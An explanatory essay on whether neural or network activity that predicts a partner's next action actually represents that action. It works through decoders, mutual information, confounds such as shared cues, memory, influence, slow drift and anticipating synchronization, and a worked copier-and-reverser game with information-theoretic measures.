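# When an agent's internal activity predicts another agent's next action, does it represent that action?

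## The question in a game between two agents

Rhesus monkeys can learn a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and each player's reward depends on both choices. While a monkey plays, some neurons in its dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe, fire differently depending on what the other monkey is about to choose. Haroush and Williams (2015) reported these neurons in *Neuronal Prediction of Opponent's Behavior during Cooperative Social Interchange in Primates* and described them as predicting a choice that the recorded monkey did not yet know.

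Neuroscientists have similar findings from other tasks, and machine-learning researchers have them from artificial networks trained to play or work alongside others. Researchers often describe such findings in stronger terms. Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues (2017) found neurons whose activity, during a delay before another agent acted, varied with the choice that agent would make. They titled their paper *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others’ choices*. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, a review of this work, defines prediction studies as those looking for a neural substrate that "represents another’s imminent action not yet performed", and in the same sentence treats this as equivalent to predicting the other's choice. The question is whether representing an action is equivalent to predicting it.

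### Notation, decoders and bits

A is the agent under study, and B is its partner, whether the two cooperate or compete. The letter r stands for A's internal state, a measured pattern of activity inside A, such as the firing rates of a hundred neurons or the values of the hidden units in a network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses "internal state" as a neutral term for something that may or may not turn out to be a representation, and this report does the same. The letter b stands for B's upcoming action, which happens after the researcher measures r. In these terms, the monkey experiment found that r and b are statistically dependent, so knowing one helps in guessing the other.

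Researchers usually establish this with a decoder, which people who study artificial networks call a probe. A decoder is a simple model that predicts b from r. The researcher fits it on some of the trials and tests it on the rest. Its decoding accuracy is the share of test trials on which its prediction matches what B did next.

An accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy someone could reach with no access to r. Medical News Today reports accuracies in the monkey study of 79% for the opponent's coming choice and 66% for the monkey's own. But the monkeys defected more often than they cooperated, according to Harvard Medical School, where the researchers worked, so 50% may not be the right chance level. If they had defected on 70% of trials (a made-up figure), always guessing "defect" would have been right 70% of the time, only 9 percentage points below the reported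 79%. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the decoder on equal numbers of both choices.

Accuracy mixes up how regular B is with how much r adds. Mutual information keeps these apart. It starts from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the standard definition, which in the present notation reads

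I(r; b) = H(b) − H(b | r)

where H(b | r) is the average uncertainty about b that remains once r is known. Mutual information is the uncertainty that r removes.

Suppose B goes left or right with equal probability, so that H(b) is one bit, and r is either high or low. B goes left on 75% of the trials where r is high, and right on 75% of the trials where r is low. A decoder that outputs "left" for high and "right" for low is then 75% accurate. The uncertainty about b that remains once r is known is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81 bits, so r carries about 0.19 bits of information about b. Although this accuracy is halfway between guessing and certainty, r removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty. If B instead goes left on 75% of trials whatever r is, a decoder that always outputs "left" is still 75% accurate, but r carries no information about b.

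### What "representation" adds to "correlation"

Mutual information is symmetric, so r carries exactly as much information about b as b carries about r. Yet nobody would say that B's turn to the left represents the firing in A's head a second earlier. Baker and colleagues make the general point that if carrying information were enough for representation, causes and effects would represent each other. When people say that A represents B's next move, they must mean a relation that runs in one direction.

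*Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can* (Novembre and Iannetti, 2021) uses a barometer to illustrate a point about causes. The needle drops before a thunderstorm but doesn't cause it. Falling air pressure causes both. If the needle drops and the day stays dry, the barometer still worked correctly, because the pressure did fall. But a forecast of rain by noon would be false that day, and anyone who took in the washing because of it would have done so for nothing.

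The forecast has a content, which is what it presents as being the case (rain by noon), and it can be wrong because it has a content. It also guides what someone does. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, draw the same distinction between a map, which can misrepresent a region, and smoke or tree rings, which carry information about a fire or a tree's age but cannot misrepresent anything. Philosophers agree on this about as much as they agree on anything about representation. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, likewise holds that a system able to represent should also be able to misrepresent, though theorists disagree about how to explain that ability.

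A barometer can serve as a forecast if someone uses it as one. A sailor who shortens sail whenever the needle drops is treating the drop as a warning of bad weather, and on a calm day the warning is false. His use of the needle doesn't change its correlation with storms. A decoder also uses r, but it belongs to the researcher. Its success shows that someone could forecast b from r, but leaves open whether anything in A does so.

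Suppose that on one trial r has the value that usually comes before "left", but B goes right. If r represents B's next move, then r was wrong on this trial, and A may have moved to block the left side and done worse as a result. If r merely correlates with B's moves, this was one of the 25% of trials that go the other way, and nothing inside A was mistaken. The decoder makes the same error in both cases. Baker and colleagues illustrate the limitation with someone who wears prism glasses that flip the visual image and reaches left for an object on the right. That person's internal states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot explain the error.

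Correlation also doesn't determine what a state represents. If r correlates with B's next move, it will often also correlate with B's previous move, the reward A expects and A's own next move. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Judged only by the information it carries, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture all at once.

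Machine learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely, for any internal state that carries information about something. Baker and colleagues do not rank the looser and stricter senses, but they note that the looser one is convenient for a good deal of mathematical work. In that sense, a decoder that reliably beats chance is enough to show that an agent represents another agent's next action. But researchers who study partners often seem to want more. Ziv Williams, the senior author of the monkey study, made a claim about what the neurons do for the monkey when he said in the Harvard Medical School announcement that the results supported a role for them in "anticipating another individual’s intentions or covert state of mind".

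A reader also can't assume that a given paper uses "represents" in one settled sense. Favela and Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, and a very large majority said that cognition involves representations. The survey also described recordings of brain activity in response to faces and other pictures. The neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the activity "responds to" the pictures and "carries information" about them, but on whether it "represents" them, their average answer was close to neutral. When the survey described a face-responsive area that had responded once to a house, they were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation. Many of them may be using "represents" in a sense closer to the barometer's than to the forecast's.

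### Why a partner is harder than a picture

In an ordinary vision experiment, the researcher shows an animal a picture and the picture causes activity in its brain, which explains why the activity depends on the picture. B's next move cannot have caused r, because it has not yet happened when the researcher measures r. If r and b reliably go together, then either something earlier influenced them both, or r affects b through A's behaviour, or both.

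A common cause does not rule out representation. A real forecast of B's move must also draw on something that already exists and bears on what B will do, such as B's habits or posture. Pohl and colleagues explicitly allow for representations that carry information about the future. Piccinini requires that a representation be able to guide behaviour toward its target even while the target is not acting on it, and a future action cannot yet act on the representation. Finding a common cause therefore does little to settle whether A's activity forecasts B's move or only correlates with it, as a barometer reading correlates with a storm.

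A and B also influence each other, whereas a picture stays the same whatever the animal does. *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience* says the field's move toward live interaction turns the participant from a passive observer into an active agent, with information flowing in both directions between people. Live interaction is more realistic, but it makes predictive activity harder to interpret. In the monkeys' game, an animal was less likely to cooperate if the other had defected on the previous trial. A neuron whose only effect is to push A toward defecting now could therefore predict that B will defect on the next trial, because B retaliates.

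Even when neither partner reacts to the other, they usually share their surroundings. Novembre and Iannetti discuss hyperscanning, the simultaneous recording of several brains, in which researchers often find that the brain rhythms of two interacting people synchronize. Nearly all such studies record the brains while they receive similar sensory input, which would produce similar responses at similar times whether or not the synchrony contributed to the interaction. *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony*, a more recent review, still describes separating real coupling from by-products of shared behaviour as a persistent challenge. Synchrony between brains differs from a prediction of b from r, but the same worry applies, because two monkeys sitting side by side over the same game have a great deal in common before either of them chooses.

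In experiments with pictures, the standard way to avoid such confounds is to randomise. If a coin toss decides which picture appears, nothing else in the experiment varies with that choice except by chance. A live partner's actions can't be randomised this way because the partner chooses them. Dumas, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Dynamic Clamp Reveals the Fronto-Parietal Network Linking Real-Time Social Coordination*, note that studies of interacting people have more sources of unconstrained variance than studies of one person. They replaced one side with a computer model. About 20 volunteers moved a finger in time with a finger on a screen, believing that another person sometimes controlled it. A program always controlled it, computing its movement from the volunteer's own movement in real time, and the researchers set whether this virtual partner would help or oppose the volunteer's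 goal. This gave them much more control because they set the rule B followed, but B's action at any given moment still depended on what the volunteer had just done.

If the experimenter went further and chose each of B's moves by tossing a coin, no state of A could predict b before it was made, because the toss would cut every link between b and what came before it. This differs from showing an animal randomly chosen pictures, which it can see once they appear. The experimenter could toss the coin early and give A a cue to the result, but then r might be tracking the cue. In practice, researchers have to vary something that influences b, such as B's rule or the identity of the partner, and infer from the results what r was tracking.

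### What turns on the answer

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether A's activity represents B's next action. An engineer who wanted to forecast B's moves by recording from A would need only the correlation. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that a brain–computer interface needs information in a form that a machine can decode, whether or not the brain itself uses it.

Whether A represents B's next action matters when someone claims that A models B. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) makes such a claim about trained networks with memory. It reports that they developed internal representations that let them collaborate with partners of differing competence, even though they had no explicit access to their partner's actions or state. A claim like this implies predictions about untested cases. For example, A should act on its forecast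 of B's action even when the forecast is false. A correlation between A's internal activity and B's next action is not enough to support such predictions.

The difference between storing B's last move and forecasting its next one shows most clearly when A gets a new partner. Suppose B repeats its previous move nine times out of ten, and r stores only that previous move. A decoder fitted on these trials will predict b with 90% accuracy. If the new partner switches its move nine times out of ten, the same decoder's accuracy falls to 10%, but r contains no error because it still stores the previous move correctly. If r had been A's forecast, A would now be preparing for the wrong move and losing as a result, at least until it learned the new partner's habits. Pohl and colleagues warn that a dependence found in one experimental setup may not hold in another, and in research on partners, the habits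 of a particular B are part of the setup.

A system's ability to predict its partner can also depend on the partner being of a familiar kind. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of AI planners that must predict another agent's next action, gives self-projection as a plausible explanation for some of its results. On this account, once both agents believe the same things about the objects around them, a planner can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. This works well as long as the other agent is similar. If the partner would act differently in the same situation, the planner would make confident and systematic mistakes, and a test that used only similar partners would not reveal them.

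## Ways an internal state can predict a partner's next action

A recording can show r predicting b even if A is not looking ahead. A may have seen the same cue as B, may remember what B did last time, or may be about to do something that B will react to. The two series may have drifted together by chance, or a continuous link between A and B may make one series lead the other. Or A may have forecast B's action. Several of these can be true at once, and each can let a decoder predict b better than chance. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences".

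### Shared cues and shared rules

cue → r, and cue → b

Two commuters, A and B, are waiting for the same train when the board shows a change of platform. A state in A's brain that responds to the board arises just before B's first step and predicts it well, even if A has never noticed B. A shared rule has the same effect. When two cars meet on a narrow road where everyone keeps right, one driver's plan to steer right predicts that the other will steer right too.

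In *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding*, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026) simulated a parent and an infant who together keep the infant's energy and body temperature within a comfortable range. The infant senses its own body, while the parent sees only outward signs such as crying. They take turns proposing a signal, which the other accepts or rejects, and the agreed signal determines an action such as feeding or sleep. Although neither has access to the other's internal states, their estimates of the infant's bodily state quickly became similar and stayed similar as the body changed, well before they had finished learning what each lacked.

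In this simulation, Tsubamoto and Horii built the parent's state as an estimate of the infant's bodily condition. The infant's proposals depend on its own estimate of that condition, so a researcher could probably use the parent's state to predict which signal the infant would propose next. But the parent's state represents something like "hungry" or "cold", which is a cause of the infant's next proposal and not the proposal itself. So r may not represent b, even when it represents something about B and predicts b because of it.

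### Memory of a regular partner

past play → r, and past play → b

Any regularity in B's play has this effect, as with the partner that usually repeats its last move. If B cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order, a decoder learns to output "paper" whenever A's memory of B's last throw is "rock". The decoder learned the rule that paper follows rock when the researcher fitted it, and A need not contain that rule. A could be throwing at random and losing a third of the rounds while the decoder predicted B's throws with 100% accuracy.

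B may also react to A in a regular way. If B tends to punish defections or copy A's moves, A's memory of its own behaviour will predict B's next action, even if A has stored nothing about B. This explanation is nearly always possible, because most experiments on partners repeat one game for many rounds, and players usually have good reason to remember the last round.

### Influence on the partner

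r → A's action → b

The internal state can be a cause of the partner's next action. A driver decides to brake, the car slows, and the driver behind brakes too. The first driver's decision predicts the second driver's braking, whether or not the first driver has looked in the mirror.

In one comparison condition of the parent and infant simulation, Tsubamoto and Horii made the infant accept every proposal from the parent, and made the parent reject any proposal from the infant that differed from its own. The parent's internal state shapes its proposal, so that state also predicts the infant's acceptance of a particular signal. But the parent does not need to work out what the infant will accept, because the infant accepts everything.

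If A and B choose at the same time, A's plan for this round cannot affect B's choice in this round, but it can affect B's choice in the next one, as with the monkeys that became less cooperative after a defection. So when a paper reports that an animal's activity predicts its partner's choice, it matters whether the partner could already have seen that animal act on that activity.

### Slow drift

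r changes slowly, b changes slowly, and no arrow connects them

Behavior and neural recordings can drift over a session, as when an animal gets tired or full, or when an electrode shifts and a neuron appears to fire less. If B happens to defect more in the second half of a session and a neuron in A happens to fire more then, the neuron will "predict" B's defections although the two have no causal connection.

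In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule called such findings nonsense correlations. He illustrated them with a correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a more recent example, in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported, as satire, that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

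The error arises because a standard significance test treats 200 trials as 200 independent observations. If each series changes course only two or three times in the session, there are effectively only a few independent observations, and those changes can easily coincide by chance. Testing many neurons makes it more likely that at least one will show such a coincidence.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with firing rates that drifted at random, and generated a behavioural variable independently of them. In one version, the variable switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, like the choices of a partner who cooperates for a long stretch and then defects for another. In the other, it drifted smoothly. A standard test found a significant relationship between the firing rates and the variable in all 1,000 simulations of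 each version.

The usual safeguard, testing the decoder on trials it was not fitted to, did not solve the problem. Neighbouring trials resemble each other, so a test trial picked at random sits among training trials that are almost identical to it. With random test trials, the decoder did better than a guess made without the neurons in 100% of simulations. When Harris tested on unbroken runs of trials instead, it still did better in 54% of simulations with the switching variable and 92% with the drifting one. Fitting only on earlier trials and testing on later ones reduced these figures to 1% and 61%.

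Harris defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds across repetitions of the whole experiment. By this definition, two unrelated drifts don't correlate, whereas the effect of a shared cue would recur each time. Repetition does not remove every common cause. In his example, recording quality and the animal's performance both decline in a series of sessions, so activity and behaviour go down together. The most reliable method in his comparison requires the experimenter to generate one of the two series at random, so it can't be used for a live partner's choices.

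### Coupled systems, where one runs ahead

x → x after a delay, and x → y at once

So far B's actions have come one at a time, but two people who dance or carry a table together influence each other continuously. A continuous link can make one system run ahead of another, which physicists call anticipating synchronization. *Anticipated synchronization*, by Calvo, Chialvo and colleagues, describes the simplest case.

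Let x(t) describe B at time t, for instance the position of B's hand, and let y(t) be some quantity inside A. B's hand moves according to

dx/dt = −αx(t) + f(x(t−τ))

where α is a positive number. The first term pulls x back towards zero. The second pushes it by an amount that depends on where x was τ seconds ago. The function f can take any form, including one that makes x chaotic and so very hard to predict by other means. The quantity inside A follows almost the same equation:

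dy/dt = −αy(t) + f(x(t))

The only difference is that the push on y depends on where x is now. To compare y with the position that x will reach τ seconds later, define the gap between them as Δ(t) = y(t) − x(t+τ). Moving the first equation forward by τ shows that x(t+τ) changes at the rate −αx(t+τ) + f(x(t)). Subtract this from the rate of change of y, and the two f(x(t)) terms cancel, which leaves

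dΔ/dt = −αΔ(t), so that Δ(t) = Δ(0)e^(−αt)

The gap shrinks toward zero whatever its initial size. If α is 1 per second, less than 1% of the gap remains after five seconds. From then on, y almost exactly matches the value x will have τ seconds later, for any f and any delay.

y can anticipate x without anything travelling backwards in time, because each value of x affects y immediately but affects x itself only after the delay. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) describes an experiment with two lasers arranged like this. The first laser received its own light back after a delay, and the second received the first's light almost immediately. The second laser's brightness rose and fell before the first's.

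A delay in the follower can also produce a lead, which is closer to the situation of an animal with slow nerves. Suppose that x follows dx/dt = f(x(t)), while y follows

dy/dt = f(y(t)) + K[x(t) − y(t−τ)]

The term in brackets compares B's present state with A's state τ seconds ago, and K sets how strongly A corrects the difference. If the correction succeeds, A's state τ seconds ago matches B's present state, so A's present state matches B's state τ seconds from now. This arrangement is more fragile. For two points moving at the same constant speed, Calvo and colleagues find that it works only if Kτ is less than π/2, because stronger corrections overshoot.

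People show something similar. *Anticipation from sensation* (Eberle, Nasuto and Hayashi, 2018) describes a study in which volunteers tracked a chaotically moving target with a cursor that showed their own movements after a delay. They came to move ahead of the target, and they moved further ahead as the delay increased, up to a limit.

Stepp and Turvey generalize from such systems. They call anticipation weak when it comes from an internal model that simulates what will happen, and strong when it comes from the way the parts of a system are connected. A baseball outfielder could in principle calculate where a ball will land, but could also get there without estimating the location, by running so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed. Stepp and Turvey argue that in strong anticipation the lead is a property of the coupled pair, not of the follower. Each part only reacts to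 present and past states, and the term that connects them is not a model of either. *Lecture 26* (2026), a blog post about Turvey's later lectures, goes further and presents prediction as something that the ecological approach to perception cannot use at all, because prediction entails representation.

At a minimum, these systems show that r running ahead of b is not enough to infer that A has calculated b. *Dynamical mechanism of anticipating synchronization in excitable systems* describes an even simpler case, in which two systems receive the same random input and each fires a pulse when pushed past a threshold. The link between them lowers the follower's threshold, so the follower fires first. Similarly, a neuron in A could fire before its counterpart in B just because it has a lower threshold.

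Perhaps A should still count as a model of B, even though no separate part of A does the modelling, because A has B's dynamics built into it. In the first pair of equations, the follower A has the same α and the same f as its partner, and removing the delay from B's equation gives A's. Calvo and colleagues write that it is as if the follower had advance knowledge of an essential part of the leader's dynamics. A principle from control theory also suggests this. Put informally, as Wonham (2018) does in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, the principle is that if a controller is good at tracking certain signals, it has inside it a model of whatever process produces them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe similar claims in cognitive science in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*.

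Some similarity between a follower and its partner seems to help the follower anticipate a great deal, but the match can be rough. Stepp and Turvey coupled a simple oscillator with two variables to a chaotic system with three, and the oscillator still ran ahead of it. They also found that mismatches made the lead less reliable. When the chaotic system abruptly changed course in that simulation, the oscillator made a large error. *Synchronization-based control for a collaborative robot* describes a similar problem with a robot called Baxter, whose own dynamics did not seem similar enough to the leader's. The researchers had to impose other dynamics, and they chose leaky integrators and harmonic oscillators, simple systems that can anticipate a range of complex ones.

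Even a perfect fit may not be enough to support the reply. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani objects that the principle's definition of a model is far too permissive. A bicycle's suspension spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the front wheel. It therefore meets the principle's criteria, but it does not contain a model of the road in any interesting sense. For Thobani, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target, and an agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The objection seems right about the equations. The presence of f in both explains why y leads x, but it does not show that A uses y as a prediction. Whether such a system represents anything depends on the theory of representation.

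### An actual forecast

B's habits, aims or posture → b, and B's habits, aims or posture → A's evidence → r → A's action

A goalkeeper watches a penalty taker's run-up, expects a shot to the left and dives left. The angle of the kicker's hips affects both the shot and the goalkeeper's expectation, so the two have a common cause, as the two commuters' movements do. The cases differ in A's internal state. The goalkeeper's expectation comes from evidence about the kicker, and the goalkeeper dives left because the expectation is of a shot to the left.

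Some psychologists use simulation to explain how people keep time with a changing rhythm. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* describes forward models, internal processes that predict the effects of a motor command from the command itself and the current state of the body and surroundings. These models can run without any movement. On this account, a musician who keeps up with a slowing partner simulates the next beat as well as reacting to the last one.

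Some philosophers think this ability to run on its own separates real representation from mere adaptation. Liu (2012), in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, attributes the view to Rick Grush and Giovanni Pezzulo and disagrees with it. Liu holds that anticipation depends fundamentally on the coupling between an agent and its surroundings, and that internal models make it more efficient. Liu compares this to a shooter who hits the target once in ten shots. A coach who could simulate ten shots and pick the best would let the shooter hit every time, but the shooter would still have to take the shot.

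An agent's ability to keep anticipating its partner after losing contact is also weaker evidence of an internal model than it looks. When Stepp and Turvey cut the link between two coupled systems in a simulation, the follower continued to anticipate the other system for a while before the two drifted apart. A researcher who recorded only that period might well conclude that the follower had an internal model.

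### A partner that copies

The explanations are easiest to compare in a game simple enough to calculate. A and B play many short games, each lasting several rounds. In every round, both choose left or right at the same moment, and A earns a point if the choices match. From the second round on, B copies A's previous move with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. A chooses its first move in each game at random and has learned to repeat it until the game ends, so across all the games A's previous move is left and right equally often. Repeating is A's best strategy because it matches B's move in 90% of rounds after the first, while switching would match in 10%.

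Just before each round after the first, a researcher records whether a unit inside A is high or low. Here are three things the unit might be.

| Unit | It is high when | How often B's next move matches it | When B fails to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory unit | A went left last round | 90% | The memory is correct |
| Plan unit | A is about to go left | 90% | A carries out the plan but earns no point |
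| Forecast unit | A expects B to go left | 90% | The forecast is false |

The memory unit stores A's last move, which predicts B's next move because B usually copies it. A plans to repeat that move, so the plan unit always has the same value as the memory unit and predicts B's move equally well. The forecast unit also always holds A's last move, because the best guess is that B will copy it. This forecast is correct in 90% of rounds.

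The chance level in this game is 50%, because B goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The uncertainty about B's next move is therefore one bit. Knowing the state of any one of the three units reduces this uncertainty to −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so each unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about B's next move.

Besides having the same averages, the three units are high and low in exactly the same rounds, so any calculation that uses only the unit's activity, the moves and the points will give the same answer for all three. A better decoder or a million more rounds won't distinguish them. Looking at the errors won't either, because the decoder is wrong in the same 10% of rounds whichever unit it reads.

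The data rule out some other possibilities. From the third round on, a unit that stored B's own last move would predict B's next one in only 82% of rounds. The two moves agree when B copied A both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or failed to copy both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), assuming failures are independent across rounds. Accuracy is therefore some evidence of what a unit stores, but it can't separate the three hypotheses that matter most here.

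Nor does A's success at the game separate them. One agent might work like this:

A's last move → memory → plan to repeat it

and another like this:

A's last move → memory → forecast that B will copy it → plan to match B

The first agent has only learned that repeating its own moves earns points. It need not represent anything about B, and it could learn the same habit from a slot machine with the same pattern of rewards. The second agent predicts what B will do and acts on that prediction. Both agents make the same moves and earn the same number of points. The second agent also contains all three units, so even if a researcher established that one unit represented a plan, that would not rule out a forecast elsewhere in the agent.

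A's plan also influences B in this game, but one round later. A's last move leads to both A's plan for the current round and B's move in that round, which copies it, so the plan doesn't cause B's move. The plan does cause A's current move, which B will probably copy in the following round. The plan unit therefore predicts B's next move through a common cause and the move after that through influence, each with 90% accuracy (unless the game ends first).

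To tell the units apart, the researcher would have to either change the game so that A's last move, A's plan and A's expectation of B no longer coincide, or change the unit's activity and see what A does.

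## What decoders and statistical controls can show

Many neuroscientists treat successful decoding as evidence of representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false. Their argument needs only a modest theory of representation, in which an internal state is a representation if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. They object that researchers rarely know which information a decoder has used, and so cannot tell whether the system uses it too.

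Even in the primary visual cortex, which neuroscientists understand unusually well, it can be unclear which signals a decoder uses. Neurons there respond to the orientation of lines, and those that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns about 2 millimetres across in humans. A decoder can tell from a functional MRI scan which way a striped pattern was tilted, even though the scan measures blood oxygen in blocks of tissue larger than the columns and should be too coarse to pick them out. Nobody is sure whether the decoder uses uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in the region's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern, and the brain need not use any of these.

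Even high decoding accuracy does not show that a brain area represents the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which decoders classified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area MT, although MT specialises in motion. Poor decoding is also weak evidence that a representation is absent. In some face-selective areas of the monkey brain, a decoder could not identify faces from functional MRI data, although single-neuron recordings show that these areas strongly represent face identity.

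### Linear readability and behaviour

The usual defence of the dictum relies on linear decoders, which multiply each neuron's activity by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A single neuron could do roughly the same with its inputs, so if a linear decoder succeeds, the information is in a format that another neuron could read in one step. Format matters because the cells at the back of the eye already carry all the information available to vision, and much of the brain's work is making that information usable. A more flexible decoder would prove less, because it might do some of that work itself.

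Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy". Such a decoder finds any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not a neuron computes that sum. This seems right, and it applies to the memory unit in the copying game. That unit is very easy to decode, but no part of A has to use it as a sign of B's next move.

Decoding can sometimes predict what the subject does, which suggests that the subject uses the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a scanner told shapes apart. Decoders could read the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area. Decoding from the early areas did not depend on whether people answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on trials that they got right.

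Ritchie and colleagues think such results help but are not enough, because the information in a region may only correlate with the information that guides behaviour. They would prefer researchers to start from a psychological model of how people use the information. Some models imply that people classify an object faster when the activity pattern it evokes lies further from the boundary between two categories, and two studies have found this.

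A link to behaviour is even weaker evidence when the agents are partners, because A's plan predicts A's behaviour better than anything else does. A unit that encodes A's plan and happens to predict B's move would therefore pass this test easily. As Weiskopf points out in *What Decoding Can't Do*, decoders also can't show the direction of causation. A decoder that predicts b from r works just as well if r causes b.

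### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues use more precise terms, writing s for the feature that a state might represent and n for any other feature. Here, s is B's next move (b) and n is A's last move.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | I(s;r) / H(s) | The share of the uncertainty about s that r removes |
| Specificity | I(s;r) / H(r) | The share of the variation in r that s accounts for |
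| Invariance | 1 − I(n;r∣s) / H(r∣s) | 1 if n accounts for none of the variation in r that remains once s is fixed, 0 if it accounts for all of it |
| Conditional sensitivity | I(s;r∣n) / H(s∣n) | The share of the uncertainty about s remaining after n that r removes |

All four range from 0 to 1. Pohl and colleagues also ask whether the system uses the state. They call this functionality, and assessing it requires a causal test.

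In the copying game, the memory unit removes 0.531 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about B's next move, so its sensitivity is 0.531. Its specificity is also 0.531, because the unit is high in half of the rounds and so also has an entropy of 1 bit.

When A's last move is held fixed, the memory unit no longer varies. It is always high in the rounds after A went left, so it cannot help to pick out the 10% of those rounds in which B will fail to copy. Its conditional sensitivity is therefore 0/0.469 = 0. Its invariance is 1 − 0.469/0.469 = 0, because knowing B's next move leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the unit, and also knowing A's last move removes all of it.

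Pohl and colleagues warn that leaving out a relevant feature can change the conclusion. Suppose the red apples in an experiment are ripe more often than the green ones. A neuron that responds to redness will then look sensitive to ripeness unless the analysis includes colour. Similarly, a researcher who ignored A's last move would find a sensitivity of 0.531 to B's next move and see no sign that the unit stores something else.

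But a conditional sensitivity of 0 does not show that A has no forecast. The forecast unit's conditional sensitivity is also 0, because that unit always matches the memory unit in this game. Pohl and colleagues recommend separating ripeness from colour by using a variety of apple that can be ripe while still green.

### Adding partners that reverse

The equivalent for partners is to add reversers, which do the opposite of A's last move with probability 0.9. Suppose A plays half of its games against copiers and half against reversers. Each partner wears a badge that shows its kind, and A has learned to repeat its move against a copier and switch against a reverser.

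| | Memory unit, copiers only | Forecast unit, copiers only | Memory unit, both kinds | Forecast unit, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Conditional sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Invariance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A last went left, B is equally likely to be a copier, which will probably go left, or a reverser, which will probably go right, so the memory unit no longer helps predict B's next move. The forecast unit also reflects the badge, so it matches B's next move in 90% of rounds against both kinds. A's last move alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about B's next move, and the forecast unit removes 0.531 bits of it. The forecast unit's invariance is 1 because, for a given move by B, the forecast is unrelated to A's last move.

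The plan unit does just as well, because A still wants to match B and so plans to go wherever it expects B to go. To separate the plan from the forecast, the researcher has to change what earns points. Suppose that in half of the games against each kind of partner, A earns a point for choosing differently from B. In those games, A's plan is the opposite of its forecast. The plan unit's accuracy over all the games falls to 50%, while the forecast unit's stays at 90%. The forecast unit's conditional sensitivity is 0.531 even when the researcher holds fixed both A's last move and its plan.

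A researcher can also hold too much fixed. A's last move and the badge together determine the forecast, so holding both fixed makes the forecast unit's conditional sensitivity drop to 0 again. The same would happen to any forecast that A works out from evidence the researcher has measured in full. The researcher therefore needs to hold fixed the rival candidates for what r stores, rather than everything A knows. A's last move is both a rival and a piece of evidence, so the experiment has to break the usual link between that move and B's next move.

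The mixed games also support an argument for linear decoding. Suppose a researcher records from a part of A that contains a memory unit and a badge unit, but nothing that combines them. Neither unit alone carries any information about B's next move. A flexible decoder could learn to combine them and reach 90% accuracy, but then the decoder would be doing the forecasting. Logistic regression, a common linear decoder, would stay at chance because it only adds up the units' separate contributions. If logistic regression did predict B's move, something in A must already have combined the two, though perhaps only to plan A's own move.

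### Controls for A's moves and observations

With real recordings, a researcher can control for A's own moves by giving them to the decoder. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) fit one decoder on baseline variables and another on the same variables plus the internal state r, then subtract one score from the other. For a claim about partners, the baseline should include A's past actions and its planned action. Because a plan can't be observed directly, A's next action has to stand in for it. If r still improves the prediction, neither memory of A's own moves nor the influence of A's next action on B can explain the improvement.

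The subtraction works better than fitting separate decoders to the baseline and to r and comparing their scores. In the copying game, for example, a unit could have high activity only when B is about to break its habit. Alone, the unit carries no information about whether B will go left or right, but a flexible enough decoder could combine it with A's last move to predict B's move exactly. Comparing separate scores would rank this unit below one that only stores A's last move.

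However, controlling for A's plan can hide a real forecast. If A predicts its partner's action by working out what A itself would do, as *Observe, Share, or Predict?* suggests some AI planners do, its forecast and its plan may be the same whenever the partner resembles A. Pairing A with partners that have different aims would make the two differ.

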